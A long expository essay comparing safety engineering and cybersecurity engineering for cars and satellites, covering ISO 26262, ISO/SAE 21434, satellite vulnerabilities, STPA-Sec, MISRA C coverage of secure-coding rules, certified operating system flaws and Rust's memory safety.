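Both analyses consider the severity of the crash, but they have little else in common. The security analysis has no counterpart to exposure, because an attacker can choose when to attack, as with the boiler's counter. If a brake fault is dangerous only on a sharp, icy bend, the safety engineers might rate it S3, E1 and C3, which adds up to 7, or ASIL A. An intruder who can read the car's speed, steering angle and outside temperature can wait until the car reaches such a bend before sending the forged message.

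Security work can also require more than safety work. Suppose an attacker locks the parking brake of every car of one model while the cars are parked at home, and demands a ransom. Nobody gets hurt, so ISO 26262 would require nothing beyond normal quality management. The security engineers could rate the operational damage as major or severe and would have to deal with it.

An ASIL therefore can't serve as a security grade. SAE J3061, a 2016 guidebook that preceded the security standard, finds "no direct correspondence" between an ASIL and the risk of a safety-related threat, as quoted by LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools. ISO/SAE 21434 has its own scale in an annex, the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), which runs from 1 to 4 and determines how rigorous the security work should be. In the annex's example, the level depends on the impact and on how close the attacker has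 to get. An attack that causes unintended braking but requires physical contact with the car gets CAL 2, while the malfunction that causes the same crash gets ASIL D, the highest ASIL.

A high ASIL does not protect a part against attack either. Breier and Hou cite experiments in which researchers deliberately disturbed processors with ASIL D certificates, even though these processors run every instruction on two cores and compare the results. Equipment for disturbing a chip's power supply at the right moment starts at tens of dollars, and one well-timed disturbance can make a processor skip the instruction that checks a password or a signature.

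### How the two standards refer to each other

The first edition of ISO 26262 did not explicitly address cybersecurity, and the second does so only briefly. The management part of the second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), lists "references to cyber-security" among the main changes. According to the training company Tonex, the binding reference requires an organisation to create and maintain "effective communication channels" between functional safety, cybersecurity and other relevant groups.

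Ward (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to the system safety mailing list, finds it interesting that this requirement appears under safety culture. David Ward works for HORIBA MIRA, a British vehicle engineering company. He was replying to Martyn Thomas, who didn't have a copy of the standard and had assumed that if security "must be considered", the hazard analysis must include attacks and engineers must deal with the dangerous ones. The provisions Ward described were weaker: the communication channel, a mention, in the software part, of aligning the development processes, and an informative annex.

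The two-page annex sets no requirements. It suggests points at which the teams might exchange information during management, early design and development, and after production starts. An assessor can therefore object if a company has no channel between its safety and security teams, but not if the company ignores the annex. The standard still covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and it is debatable whether a brake computer malfunctions when it correctly obeys a forged message.

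The security standard's reference to the safety standard is stronger than the one in the other direction. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) has exactly one normative reference, meaning a document whose content counts as part of the standard's requirements. That document is Part 3 of the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which defines severity, exposure and controllability, so the security team can't invent its own scale for injuries.

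J3061, which the security standard replaced, gave detailed examples of how the safety and security processes could interact. Ward noted in 2019 that the draft of the new standard had nothing equivalent, so that guidance may have been lost.

### What the UN regulations add

Companies follow both standards voluntarily or because their customers require it. UN Regulations 155 and 156 are law in the countries that apply them, which include the members of the EU but not the United States. In those countries, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it.

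Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of that approval. The manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system (established processes for finding, handling and monitoring cyber risks) and must carry out a risk assessment for the vehicle. The assessment has to consider the threats in the regulation's Annex 5, which Breier and Hou say include debugging ports left over from development and the theft of cryptographic keys. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. LDRA notes that it cites ISO/SAE 21434 as a reference for cybersecurity skills. Following the standard therefore helps a manufacturer prepare for approval but doesn't replace it.

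Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must be able to identify the software in each vehicle, protect updates against tampering and work out whether an update affects safety or anything the authority has already approved. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle must return to its previous software or go into a safe state. Suppose the manufacturer of the car with the hacked phone unit plans a fix that also changes how the brake computer checks its messages. A mistake in the fix could make the brakes ignore genuine requests. The regulation requires the manufacturer to check for such mistakes before sending the update, so safety engineers must check the security team's fix.

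Little is public about the next editions of the standards. ISO's catalogue has listed Part 9 of ISO 26262, which deals with ASILs, as "to be revised" since July 2024, but it doesn't show what the new text will include on security. ISO/SAE 21434 cites the 2018 edition of Part 3 by date, and under ISO's rules only the dated edition then applies. If a new edition of ISO 26262 changed the severity classes, security engineers would have to keep using the old ones until their own standard was updated. ISO and SAE are also publishing a specification, PAS 8475, that develops the CAL scale and adds a target for how infeasible an attack should be once protective measures are in place.

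### Whether parallel processes are enough

The best argument for parallel processes is that safety and security ratings change at different rates. The ASIL for unintended braking stays at D for as long as people drive in traffic, whereas the risk value for the attack can go from 2 to 5 in an afternoon. If one rating covered both, the company would have to reopen its safety analysis whenever someone published a new method of attack. Another reason to separate them is that most of the security team's work is unrelated to crashes. Separation isn't compulsory, though. J3061 followed the structure of ISO 26262 closely enough for a company to combine the activities phase by phase, and LDRA thinks one test team could do both jobs.

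In *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues argue that having separate standards, teams and authorities for safety and security can produce a system that has a valid safety certificate but is open to attack. They tested this on a planned fleet of mining vehicles, some of which an operator above ground would drive remotely. They first did an ordinary hazard analysis under IEC 62061, the machinery standard, then repeated it with malicious people and every connection they might use included. The second analysis found hazards that the first had missed because their causes weren't failures.

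That is a good reason for safety engineers not to work alone. It is weaker evidence against the car industry's arrangement, because Hänninen and colleagues compared a wider safety analysis with a narrower one, not with a safety analysis and a full threat analysis done side by side, which might have found the same hazards. They also don't report how many hazards they found, and they were testing their own method.

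A more serious problem is that the two teams can reach opposite decisions about the same crash. An attacker might have to open up part of the car to reach the brakes. One of the standard's three example methods rates feasibility only by how far away the attacker can be, so every physical attack is rated very low. Another uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general scale for software flaws, and multiplies four numbers by 8.22. Breier and Hou show that this method also rates every physical attack very low. The number for physical access is 0.20, so even if everything else is as easy as the scale allows, the result is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Under either method, the risk value for a fatal crash caused by such an attack is 2, and the company may well decide to accept that risk.

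This is fairly sensible for an attack on one car, since a person who can open up the car can also cut the brake hose. But if every car of the model uses the same secret key to authenticate its brake messages, an attacker can buy a brake computer from a scrapyard, take their time extracting the key, and then forge messages to any car whose network they can reach. Breier and Hou point out that both methods give a fleet-wide key readable through an open debugging port the same rating as a key inside a specially hardened chip. The points method can rate the two differently, but only if the analyst considers that an attacker could extract the key from a scrapyard part.

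The security team could accept this risk without breaking any rule of its standard. If it bases the decision on assumptions, it has to record its reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which the company can then monitor. A safety engineer who read "very low, because the attack needs physical access" next to a hazard rated ASIL D would probably ask how many cars share the key. ISO 26262 requires a channel for raising that question, but the company decides whether anyone has to ask it, or answer it before the car goes on sale.

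## The case for extending safety-critical engineering to missions and security

When safety and security teams disagree about a car, the question is usually whether someone could get hurt. That question often doesn't help with an uncrewed satellite. Suppose a company has a small satellite that photographs ships for insurers. A software bug could permanently drain its battery, or an intruder could take it over and sell the pictures. Either could put the company out of business without injuring anyone.

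Seidel and Beier count such losses as safety matters. In their work on space software, "safety-critical" includes mission-critical and security-critical concerns, because a fault on an uncrewed spacecraft can make the mission fail, wreck expensive hardware, leak confidential data or leave the operators unable to control the craft. They adopt this meaning only for their own paper, but the argument behind it is more general and has three premises:

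1. These losses are serious even when nobody gets hurt.
2. The defects that cause them are the same ones that cause accidents.
3. Safety engineering already has methods for preventing those defects.

If all three are true, engineers should use those methods wherever such a loss is possible.

### Space agencies already grade lost missions

Most people in the space industry would agree that losing a mission is serious. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from the Ariane 4 that couldn't handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. Both guidance computers ran the same program, so both shut down. The rocket destroyed itself and its four scientific satellites within a minute of launch, though nobody was hurt.

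NASA's definition of safety-critical software already includes mission failure. It puts software for crewed spacecraft in class A and software for uncrewed ones in class B, with most of the same requirements. The European space standard for software quality, ECSS-Q-ST-80C, sorts software into categories A to D by the worst consequence of a failure. A death is "catastrophic" and leads to category A, and losing the mission is "critical" and normally leads to category B. The ship-watching satellite's software could therefore need the second-strictest treatment even though it can't hurt anyone.

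These schemes support extending safety-critical engineering to missions. They give weaker support for extending it to security, because the grade, like an integrity level, does not reflect how likely an attack is.

In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020), an MIT engineer who studies accidents, goes further by proposing a definition that combines safety and security. She argues that people can define terms however they like, so they should choose the definition that best helps to prevent the problem. Her definition implies that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability, and that security involves more than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

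### What researchers found in satellites

Part of the evidence for the second premise, that the same defects cause accidents and break-ins, is a 2023 study by Willbold and colleagues, which Seidel and Beier draw on. Willbold's team obtained the onboard software of three satellites and found 13 vulnerabilities. OPS-SAT, an experimental satellite of the European Space Agency, had a command that set the name of a log file. The software copied the name into a fixed-size area of memory without checking its length, as the centrifuge's receiving code did with its messages. In an emulator, the researchers used one command with an overlong name to run their own code on the satellite's main computer. An operator who typed too long a name could have crashed the same computer by accident.

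Other flaws had no equivalent among accidents. The developers of OPS-SAT had switched off authentication on one of its radios when they built the software, and ESTCube-1, an Estonian university satellite, had never had any. Anyone with a suitable ground station could have sent commands to either satellite, but a stranger would not do so by mistake.

Willbold and colleagues also surveyed 19 satellite professionals about 17 satellites. Nine had some protection against outsiders taking control and three had none. For the other five, the respondents didn't know or wouldn't say. Keeping the radio protocol secret was as common a defence as encryption, with five satellites each. Unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, were common, but only two respondents reported penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. None reported fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual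 inputs. One respondent wrote: "We focused on providing a functioning system instead of a secure one". The sample is small and European, but several participants in *Unencrypted Flying Objects* (2025), a study of university satellite teams, also said that security got limited attention in industry.

The newest evidence comes from *SatBleed*, in which Planta, Rederlechner and colleagues (2026) took apart ready-made satellite radio modules from three suppliers and listed 14 flaws. The worst arose because one supplier, GomSpace, sells the same module for satellites and for ground stations. The module has to answer operators' requests for its settings when it is on a satellite, but it also answers such requests when it is in a ground station. An attacker can therefore pose as the satellite and get the ground station to send the secret key that authenticates commands.

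Planta and colleagues inferred from recordings of satellites' routine signals that 28 of 64 active missions with this module were probably open to takeover. They confirmed the flaw on real equipment but didn't attack any satellite. They call 28 a lower bound, but that is right only if operators use GomSpace's own ground station and haven't had its software changed.

They labelled only one of the 14 flaws as memory corruption, though another was a debugging service that let its user overwrite memory. Most of the rest were weak or missing checks on who was giving commands. Idan, Cohen Galor and colleagues (2026) reported a larger share of memory problems in *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems*, after running automatic checking tools on 126 public collections of satellite code. Of the 2,827 warnings they kept, 32.4 per cent concerned memory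 safety, the largest group. The share fell to 17.3 per cent when they left out the tool that had produced about half of the warnings. They checked a sample of 360 warnings by hand and judged 22 per cent to be false alarms, but didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the others.

Part of the difference comes from how people search for defects. Code scanners are good at detecting a suspicious copy instruction but bad at detecting a missing password check, which an attacker will notice first. The second premise is therefore true of an important group of defects, but the satellite evidence doesn't support it as a general rule.

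### Why satellites are the best case for the argument

When intruders got into the Saudi plant's safety controllers, engineers could walk up to the cabinets, disconnect them and load clean software. Nobody can do that to a satellite in orbit, so every repair has to go through its radio, which the intruder may control. If the intruder replaces the radio's software and locks the owners out, the owners lose the satellite even though it still works.

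Satellites can recover from faults by, for example, restarting a frozen program or switching to a backup unit. Planta and colleagues write that these recovery methods rarely withstand deliberate manipulation, so a compromised satellite is almost impossible to reset. They describe how malware could copy itself to a backup computer that is normally switched off, then make the main computer appear to have failed. The operators would switch to the backup, as trained, and hand control to the malware. This attack is hypothetical, but it would need only the ordinary backup arrangements that make a satellite reliable.

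Satellites are also harder to patch than systems on the ground. A bad update to the radio can cut a satellite off permanently, so operators avoid updates. ESTCube-1's team said uploading new software took several days to a week. Idan and colleagues found no way to update the software in orbit for 78 of their 126 collections. Some collections contain only part of a satellite's software, so these figures don't give the share of satellites that lack updates.

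Office IT security depends heavily on fixing flaws after someone finds them. Safety engineers do most of their work before a system is first used, because they can't wait for an airliner to crash to learn what was wrong with it. A satellite's owners are in much the same position with security flaws, since any they miss before launch may remain for the whole mission.

### Where safety methods fall short

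The third premise, that safety engineering already has the methods, needs qualifying. OPS-SAT had a precaution that a safety engineer would recognise. Before anyone could change which software the satellite started from, a setting called "critical commands" had to be on, which protected against operator mistakes. But an ordinary command turned the setting on with no further check, so an intruder only had to send that command first.

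Length checks and error codes have similar limits. GomSpace's protocol attaches a 32-bit code to each command to prove who sent it. Thirty-two bits is enough to guard against random noise, as the link between the turbine buildings showed. But an attacker can try all 4.3 billion codes, and Planta and colleagues calculate that this could take under ten hours over a radio link running at 50 million bits a second. On the slow radios of many small satellites, it would take years. Even with a fast radio, a satellite in low orbit is in range for only minutes at a time, so the attempt would take days or weeks unless a whole fleet shared one key.

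*Trust Without Boundaries* (Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues, 2026) examines NASA's core Flight System, a framework of ready-made onboard software that has flown on more than 40 NASA missions. The design, which has served reliability well, treats the programs on a spacecraft as trusted. They share one area of memory, and any of them can restart another or change the spacecraft's clock. In a NASA simulator, the researchers planted a malicious program and ran five experiments in which it used only functions the framework allows. The program could interfere far beyond its own job, and its actions were hard to tell from normal ones.

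The experiments began with the attacker's program already on board, so they show how far a break-in could spread, not how likely one is. They also don't show that safety engineering has no answer, because car and aircraft standards require developers to stop less critical software from disturbing more critical software on the same computer, which would have limited the malicious program too. The framework was reliable without meeting that requirement, but the argument for extending safety-critical engineering depends on software built to a strict safety standard, not just reliable software.

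### STPA-Sec: starting from the loss

Some supporters of a single discipline think that safety engineers' older methods also need replacing. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) start from the premise that security specialists, like safety specialists, are trying to prevent losses. Most security analyses begin with threats, but Young and Leveson begin by examining how the organisation of the whole system allowed it to get into a state that a threat could exploit.

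STPA-Sec is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). According to the *STPA Primer*, a tutorial, STPA rests on a model of accidents from systems theory instead of reliability theory. In Leveson's lecture slides, *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, the aim is to enforce limits on how the system behaves, whereas older methods try to make each component fail less often.

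For the ship-watching satellite, the analysts would first list the losses the company can't accept: the satellite, the picture service, the secrecy of customers' pictures, and damage to someone else's spacecraft. They would then list the states that could lead to each loss, such as a collision course or an empty fuel tank. Next they would diagram who controls what. The operators send commands to the onboard computer, the computer opens the thruster valve, and position and fuel readings return through the computer to the operators.

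Then they take each command, or control action, and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities. For the command "fire the thruster for 20 seconds", they look like this:

| How the control action goes wrong | What could follow |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when the satellite needs it | The satellite hits a piece of debris |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The satellite moves into another's path |
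| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The thruster fires before the satellite has turned and pushes it the wrong way |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The tank runs dry and the satellite can no longer avoid anything |

The analysts first consider attackers at the next step, when they ask what could cause the event in each row. The thruster might fire for too long because the valve sticks, an operator types an extra zero, or a memory error turns 20 into 2,000. An intruder might send a forged command. An eavesdropper might also record a genuine command and resend it every time the satellite passes, if nothing on board checks whether a command is new. Planta and colleagues found that GomSpace's module has this weakness for commands that change its own settings. The burn might also come at the wrong time because another program has changed the clock.

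The analysts turn the answers into limits. For example, they might limit each thruster firing to 30 seconds, whoever sends the command. That stops the extra zero, the memory error and a forged command for 2,000 seconds from causing a longer firing, provided a separate part of the system enforces the limit. The satellite also needs a second valve in case the first one sticks.

The method is appealing because one limit can deal with several causes, including some the analysts never thought of. But an intruder can still send 30-second commands all afternoon, so the satellite also needs a daily fuel limit that operators can lift only with a second key. An operator is unlikely to make the same mistake fifty times, so the analysts would probably think of this second limit only when they asked about attackers. They can leave attackers until late in the analysis, but they still have to consider them.

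### Can engineers treat accidental and intentional malfunction alike?

Ladkin makes a similar claim without asking for a new method. In a message comparing fault diagrams with attack diagrams, he wrote that engineers can deal with unintentional and intentional malfunctions of electronic systems in the same way, by asking whether a malfunction is possible and what would make it less harmful. If the thruster fires too long, for example, the satellite loses fuel at the same rate whether the cause is accidental or deliberate.

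*SAFE and Secure* applies this idea in a hazard analysis. It combines a security model of what an adversary can do with the fault categories used in safety work, so that analysts can separate the immediate effect on a component from its cause. For example, a command to the thruster may go missing, arrive late or altered, or arrive when nobody sent it. Radio noise can cause the first three, and an attacker can cause all four.

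An attacker can also coordinate several effects. Planta and colleagues describe malware that uses the satellite's power and alters the battery readings so the battery seems to be wearing out normally. As with the infusion pump's two processors, such a combination would hardly ever occur by chance, so Ladkin's claim holds only for individual malfunctions.

### Secrets have no safe state

Ladkin's claim doesn't cover losses that happen without a malfunction. If the satellite sends its pictures down unencrypted, anyone under its path with the right receiver can copy them, even though the camera, computer and radio all work as designed. STPA-Sec can include this loss because the analysts listed it at the start, and they can record "sends pictures without encryption" as an unsafe control action. But someone has to think of the eavesdropper first, since nothing in the satellite's behaviour would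 reveal the problem.

Some standard safety measures don't protect secrets. Turning off a boiler's gas makes it safe, but switching off a satellite doesn't bring back a picture that a competitor has already copied. Duplication can even make secrets less secure. A second ground station with the same secret key makes the company less likely to lose contact with the satellite, but it also gives a thief another place to steal the key. Careful specification and testing still help, because a program that sends out more memory than it should is faulty. But the methods for keeping secrets come from security engineering, and the widened definition doesn't supply them.

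### If everything is critical

A common worry is that a wider definition of "safety-critical" would dilute safety. For example, the operators of a large satellite near the end of its life can use the last of its fuel to extend the mission by a year, or keep it to steer the satellite into an empty stretch of ocean when it comes down, which protects people on the ground. If both uses are "safety-critical", the term doesn't help the operators choose between them.

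One set of methods can serve several kinds of loss without treating them as equal. The European scheme ranks death above a lost mission but requires careful engineering for both, and analysts who use STPA-Sec can also rank their losses. This answers the worry as long as the ranking stays in the documents people use to make decisions. Seidel and Beier's definition does no harm in a paper on programming, but the same wording in a contract or regulation could remove a distinction that someone will need.

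*Safety and Cybersecurity* (Bennett, 2016), a message to the system safety mailing list, quotes the safety researcher Drew Rae. Rae thought it naive to treat safety requirements like any others, because that assumes a system is either correct or incorrect and that someone has specified "correct" properly. But Rae was also unhappy with separating safety neatly from cybersecurity, maintenance and project management, since these turn up in accident reports. Bennett agreed, and wanted no separate silos for safety, security and ordinary functions.

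### The cost

Strict integrity levels are expensive to meet. A student team with a small budget can't meet the 71 objectives set for an airliner's most critical software, and if the rules required it, the team would probably not build a satellite. For this reason, *Unencrypted Flying Objects* makes its recommendations for groups with little time, money or security expertise.

Leveson's slides describe the systems approach as "orders of magnitude less expensive". This is the inventor's estimate, and it concerns analysis and engineering in general. Much of the cost of a high assurance level comes from testing every decision in the code and having independent people check the results, and a cheaper analysis doesn't reduce those costs.

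A better answer is to grade the software. The ship-watching company might apply strict methods to the few parts that could cause the loss of the satellite, such as the radio, the command handler and the update program, and ordinary methods to the program that compresses pictures. This works only if the picture program can't reach those parts. Under the core Flight System it could, so the company would have to pay to isolate it first.

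The grade should also reflect how many satellites one flaw can affect. A worn-out battery ends one mission, but a flaw in a radio that 64 missions share could end many of them. An attacker who found the flaw in one satellite would have every reason to try it on the others. A company that bases its grade on the price of a single satellite would therefore set it too low.

### Whether joint analysis needs separate concepts

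Zhao objects that the wider definition removes a distinction joint analysis depends on. An attack can defeat a safety argument, as with the car's forged software update, but that doesn't make it the same kind of problem. Zhao compares this with medicine, where causes, symptoms and treatments are connected but doctors still need to tell them apart.

Zhao favours keeping safety and security work relatively independent and exchanging information at agreed points. Johnson and Kelly, two researchers on safety arguments, designed their Safety-Security Assurance Framework this way. Zhao's objection applies only to the wider definition's extension to security. Zhao's own account of safety already includes missions, since it covers intolerable harm to people, property, the environment or the mission.

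The objection partly applies to STPA-Sec, because analysts need to distinguish a mistaken operator from a hostile one when they look for causes, though not while they list losses and unsafe control actions. Analysts who no longer made that distinction would have limited each burn to 30 seconds, which would not have stopped the intruder from emptying the tank with repeated burns.

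## Whether the same engineering removes both kinds of flaw

The satellite's limit on thruster firings protected better against mistakes than against an intruder, and the same may be true of ordinary programming precautions. The centrifuge controller is a convenient test because a single overlong message can raise its speed limit, whether sent by accident or on purpose.

### Six measures for one speed limit

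The stored limit of 3,000 rpm can change in three ways. A particle can flip one of its bits, a genuine device can send the 20-byte message that ends in four As, or an intruder can send a 20-byte message that ends in 4,500.

In the earlier example, a range check that rejects any limit above 10,000 rpm stops the As but not the intruder's limit of 4,500 rpm. It also stops 19 of the 25 bit flips that would raise the limit. If no product needed more than 3,200 rpm, a tighter ceiling of 3,200 would leave the intruder with almost nothing to gain. But if a light slurry needs 4,500 rpm, the ceiling has to allow it, and the intruder can apply that limit when the bowl holds a heavy slurry.

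The programmers could instead store a checksum beside the limit and recalculate it before each use. A bit flip in the limit would cause a mismatch, and so would overwriting the limit with As. But the intruder can send 24 bytes instead of 20, replacing the limit with 4,500 and the checksum with the value that matches it, because the formula is public, as it was for the forger on Ladkin's turbine link.

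A keyed code is a checksum that nobody can calculate without a secret number, the key. It detects a flipped bit as well as an ordinary checksum does, and an intruder can't work out the right code for 4,500. But the controller needs the key to check the code, so the key is somewhere in its memory, where an out-of-bounds read might reveal it. An intruder who has copied a genuine limit of 4,500 and its code can also write both back later. If the designers put the code on the network messages instead of the stored limit, it blocks messages from outsiders but doesn't prevent the accident, because the device that adds the site code is genuine and its overlong message carries a valid code.

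Three identical controllers can use majority voting to correct a bit flipped by a particle, which would hardly ever hit the same bit in two of them. But all three receive the same 20-byte message and run the same faulty code, so they compute the same wrong limit and voting can't correct it, whoever sent the message.

With memory partitioning, the processor stops each task from writing outside its assigned region of memory. If the receiving code and the speed limit are in different regions, the processor blocks the write to address 1016 and the limit stays at 3,000. The receiving code's return address is still exposed, because it is inside that code's region. An intruder could therefore take over the receiving code and send speed requests from it, but the control program would check those requests against the true limit.

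A bounds check removes the fault itself. Before copying a message, the receiving code compares its length with 16 and rejects anything longer. This one line of code stops both the site code and the intruder, but not a particle, which changes the limit without any message.

| Measure | A particle flips a bit | A genuine message is too long | An intruder sends 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check at 10,000 | Stops 19 of 25 upward flips | Stops it | No help |
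| Checksum stored with the limit | Stops it | Stops it | No help if the message also replaces the checksum |
| Keyed code stored with the limit | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the key stays secret and old codes don't work again |
| Three identical controllers | Stops it | No help | No help |
| Memory partitioning | No help | Protects the limit | Protects the limit |
| Bounds check | No help | Stops it | Stops it |

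Range checks, checksums and duplicate controllers work against accidental faults because random faults seldom produce a convincing wrong value, or the same wrong value twice, but an attacker can do either every time. Partitioning and bounds checks work against both accidents and attacks because they apply to every message, regardless of who wrote it.

Testing and proof differ in the same way. Testers try a sample of inputs, whereas a formal verification tool analyses the code mathematically and can show that no message of any length will make it write past the buffer. Becker and Palczynski, in *Understanding “Memory Safety”*, write that tests can reveal errors but not their absence, while formal methods can rule out certain classes of error. A proof covers the messages that no tester thought of, which are the ones an attacker looks for. Becker and Palczynski work for MathWorks, which sells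 verification tools, but they admit that the tools raise false alarms and struggle with large, badly structured programs. They rate formal verification highest of seven approaches for reducing the number of memory errors, and neutral for limiting the harm from any that remain.

### Safety rules and security rules for C

Bagnara, Barr and Hill (2020) explain in *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* that C is fast partly because it omits all run-time error checking, which leaves every bounds check to the programmer. The functional safety standards for industry, cars, railways and aircraft therefore require or strongly recommend a restricted subset of the language. The 2012 edition of MISRA C, the most widely used subset, bans some features outright, including the functions that allocate and free memory while a program runs, so a program that obeys it can't use memory it has already freed.

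Security specialists wrote their own rules. In 2013 ISO and IEC published TS 17961, which contains 46 rules for secure C, all of which a software tool should be able to check. According to its introduction, security-critical and safety-critical code in practice "have the same requirements". The maintainers of MISRA C then compared their rules with those in TS 17961, and Bagnara reports the result.

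| How MISRA C:2012 deals with each TS 17961 rule | Original edition | With the 2016 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the problem directly | 22 | 35 |
| Covers it without naming it | 7 | 3 |
| Bans the feature that causes it | 11 | 8 |
| Covers part of it | 2 | 0 |
| Doesn't cover it | 4 | 0 |

The original edition therefore fully covered 40 of the 46 rules, and the amended edition covers all of them. The amendment added 14 guidelines, most of which concern C's library functions for tasks such as comparing blocks of memory or handling text. One is to validate external data, which the centrifuge's receiving code failed to do.

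Bagnara also compared the amended edition with CERT C, a secure coding standard from Carnegie Mellon University. Of the 99 rules in the 2016 version of CERT C, MISRA C fully covered 80 and missed five. The other 14 concern features that C gained in 2011, which MISRA C:2012 didn't deal with. Bagnara calls these figures preliminary and unofficial, and as a member of the MISRA C working group he has an interest in MISRA C comparing well.

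For coding mistakes, the claim about identical requirements holds up fairly well. Rules written mainly for safety already covered 87 per cent of a list drawn up for security, and 14 more guidelines covered the rest. But the requirements weren't the same when TS 17961 made the claim, and Bagnara says that neither 2013 document could replace the other. The comparison also measures only how many of the security rules MISRA C covers, not how many of MISRA C's rules a security programmer would need.

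A bigger limitation is that TS 17961 contains only rules that a tool can check in source code. It leaves out flaws such as a secret key shared by a whole fleet, or a missing check on who is giving commands, which was the most common weakness in the satellite radios. The 46 out of 46 result therefore covers the part of security where the overlap with safety was likely to be greatest.

A guideline against a flaw also doesn't guarantee that programmers avoid it. According to Bagnara and colleagues, 40 of MISRA C:2012's 173 guidelines depend on things that no tool can always determine from the code, such as whether a program can overflow a buffer. Companies may depart from most of the guidelines if they record a justification. "This message is always 16 bytes long" is a reasonable justification in an isolated plant, but once the plant has a network connection, an intruder can try sending a message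 of a different length.

### Flaws in operating systems sold for safety

If safety engineering removes the flaws that attackers use, safety-certified software should have very few of them. Evidence from two real-time operating systems, which run tasks with strict deadlines on small computers, is mixed.

In July 2019, Wind River and the security company Armis disclosed 11 flaws, nicknamed URGENT/11, in the network code of Wind River's VxWorks operating system. *Wind River VxWorks (Update A)* (2019), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, rates the worst at 9.8 out of 10 for severity. One of these is a stack overflow that a network packet with invalid options can trigger. CISA thought the overflow would most likely crash the network task, but that an attacker could also use it to run code. Wind River says six of the 11 flaws could allow this.

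The flaws affected VxWorks versions 6.5 to 6.9 and two releases of VxWorks 7, SR540 and SR610. According to Wind River, they didn't affect the editions designed for safety certification, such as VxWorks 653 and VxWorks Cert Edition. But CISA says VxWorks 653 MCE 3.x might be affected, though not its Cert Edition.

That is a point in favour of safety engineering, but it isn't clear how much credit the certification process deserves. Wind River got the network code when it bought Interpeak in 2006, and the flaws affected only versions that included that code. If the certified editions left it out, they escaped for that reason and not because an assessor found the bugs. Leaving out code is a respectable safety method, and it works against attackers too, but it protected only the customers who bought those editions. Wind River says the ordinary versions were in some industrial and medical devices,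 and CISA's advisory links to notices from Schneider Electric and from Dräger, which makes medical equipment.

QNX, BlackBerry's operating system, did worse. It was in more than 195 million vehicles when BlackBerry disclosed a flaw called BadAlloc in August 2021, according to SecurityWeek. The flaw was in *calloc*, which programs call to get memory for a list. The program passes it the number of items and the size of each, and *calloc* multiplies them. In 32-bit arithmetic the largest result is about 4.3 billion, and anything higher starts again from zero, like the boiler's counter. If a program asks for 65,537 items of 65,536 bytes each, the result is 65,536 bytes, which is room for one item. If the program then fills in the whole list, it writes far past the end of the block.

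Some of the affected products had safety certificates. The versions below come from CISA's *BadAlloc Vulnerability Affecting BlackBerry QNX RTOS* (2021). The certifications come from SecurityWeek and from QNX's pages on the Safe Kernel and the OS for Safety.

| Product | Affected versions | Safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| QNX Neutrino RTOS Safe Kernel | 1.0 | IEC 61508, SIL 3 |
| QNX OS for Safety | 1.0 and 1.0.1 | IEC 61508, SIL 3, and ISO 26262, ASIL D |
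| QNX OS for Automotive Safety | 1.0 | IEC 61508 or ISO 26262, or both |
| QNX Neutrino RTOS for Medical Devices | 1.0 and 1.1 | IEC 62304, for medical software |

The certificates may not have covered the faulty function, because it belonged to a library of ready-made code and the Safe Kernel's certificate is for the kernel, the operating system's core. Even an assessor who examined *calloc* could reasonably have judged the flaw harmless. No normal program requests four gigabytes on a small controller, and safety-critical programs usually reserve all their memory in advance. CISA says an attacker would need to control both the numbers that the program passes to *calloc* and the memory it uses afterwards. The flaws in the Triconex safety controllers, which ICS-CERT lists for firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4, were similar in that ordinary programs would not normally trigger them.

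Assessors also judge an operating system without knowing where it will run. The certificate BlackBerry publishes for QNX OS for Safety calls it a "Safety Element Out Of Context", meaning a part developed for use in many different products. Its assessors couldn't know which of those products would be on the internet.

CISA knew of no attacks that used BadAlloc. The flaw shows that a SIL 3 or ASIL D certificate doesn't guarantee that software is free of exploitable memory errors, though one flaw in code that QNX shared with its ordinary products doesn't show that certified software is as vulnerable as other software. Repairs were also slow, and CISA warned that updating such a system may mean taking the device out of service, or even sending it away to have its memory replaced. According to QNX's product brief, the current QNX OS for Safety is also certified under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's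 security standard, so its buyers no longer have to rely on the safety certificates for security.

### What Rust removes

A **memory-safe language** prevents or stops accesses outside the memory a program may use. Rust does part of this work before the program runs. *Securing Mixed Rust with Hardware Capabilities* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes its three rules. Each block of memory has one owner, and the program frees the block when the owner goes away. No reference may outlast the thing it refers to. At any moment, either one part of the program may change a piece of data or several parts may read it, but not both. The centrifuge code that kept the address of a returned block breaks these rules, so the compiler would reject it.

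The compiler can't know how long a message will be, so Rust checks the bounds of each array access while the program runs. A faulty program still contains the mistake, but the write to address 1016 never happens. Seidel and Beier pointed out that Rust doesn't prevent stack overflows on simple processors. They recommend the tool flip-link, which places the stack below the program's variables. An overflowing stack then runs off the end of physical memory and triggers a hardware exception instead of changing the speed limit.

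The best evidence that this works in practice comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. In 2019 memory errors made up 76 per cent of its vulnerabilities. Google then wrote more and more of its new code in Rust without replacing all the old C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20 per cent in 2025. Google found one memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for its C and C++.

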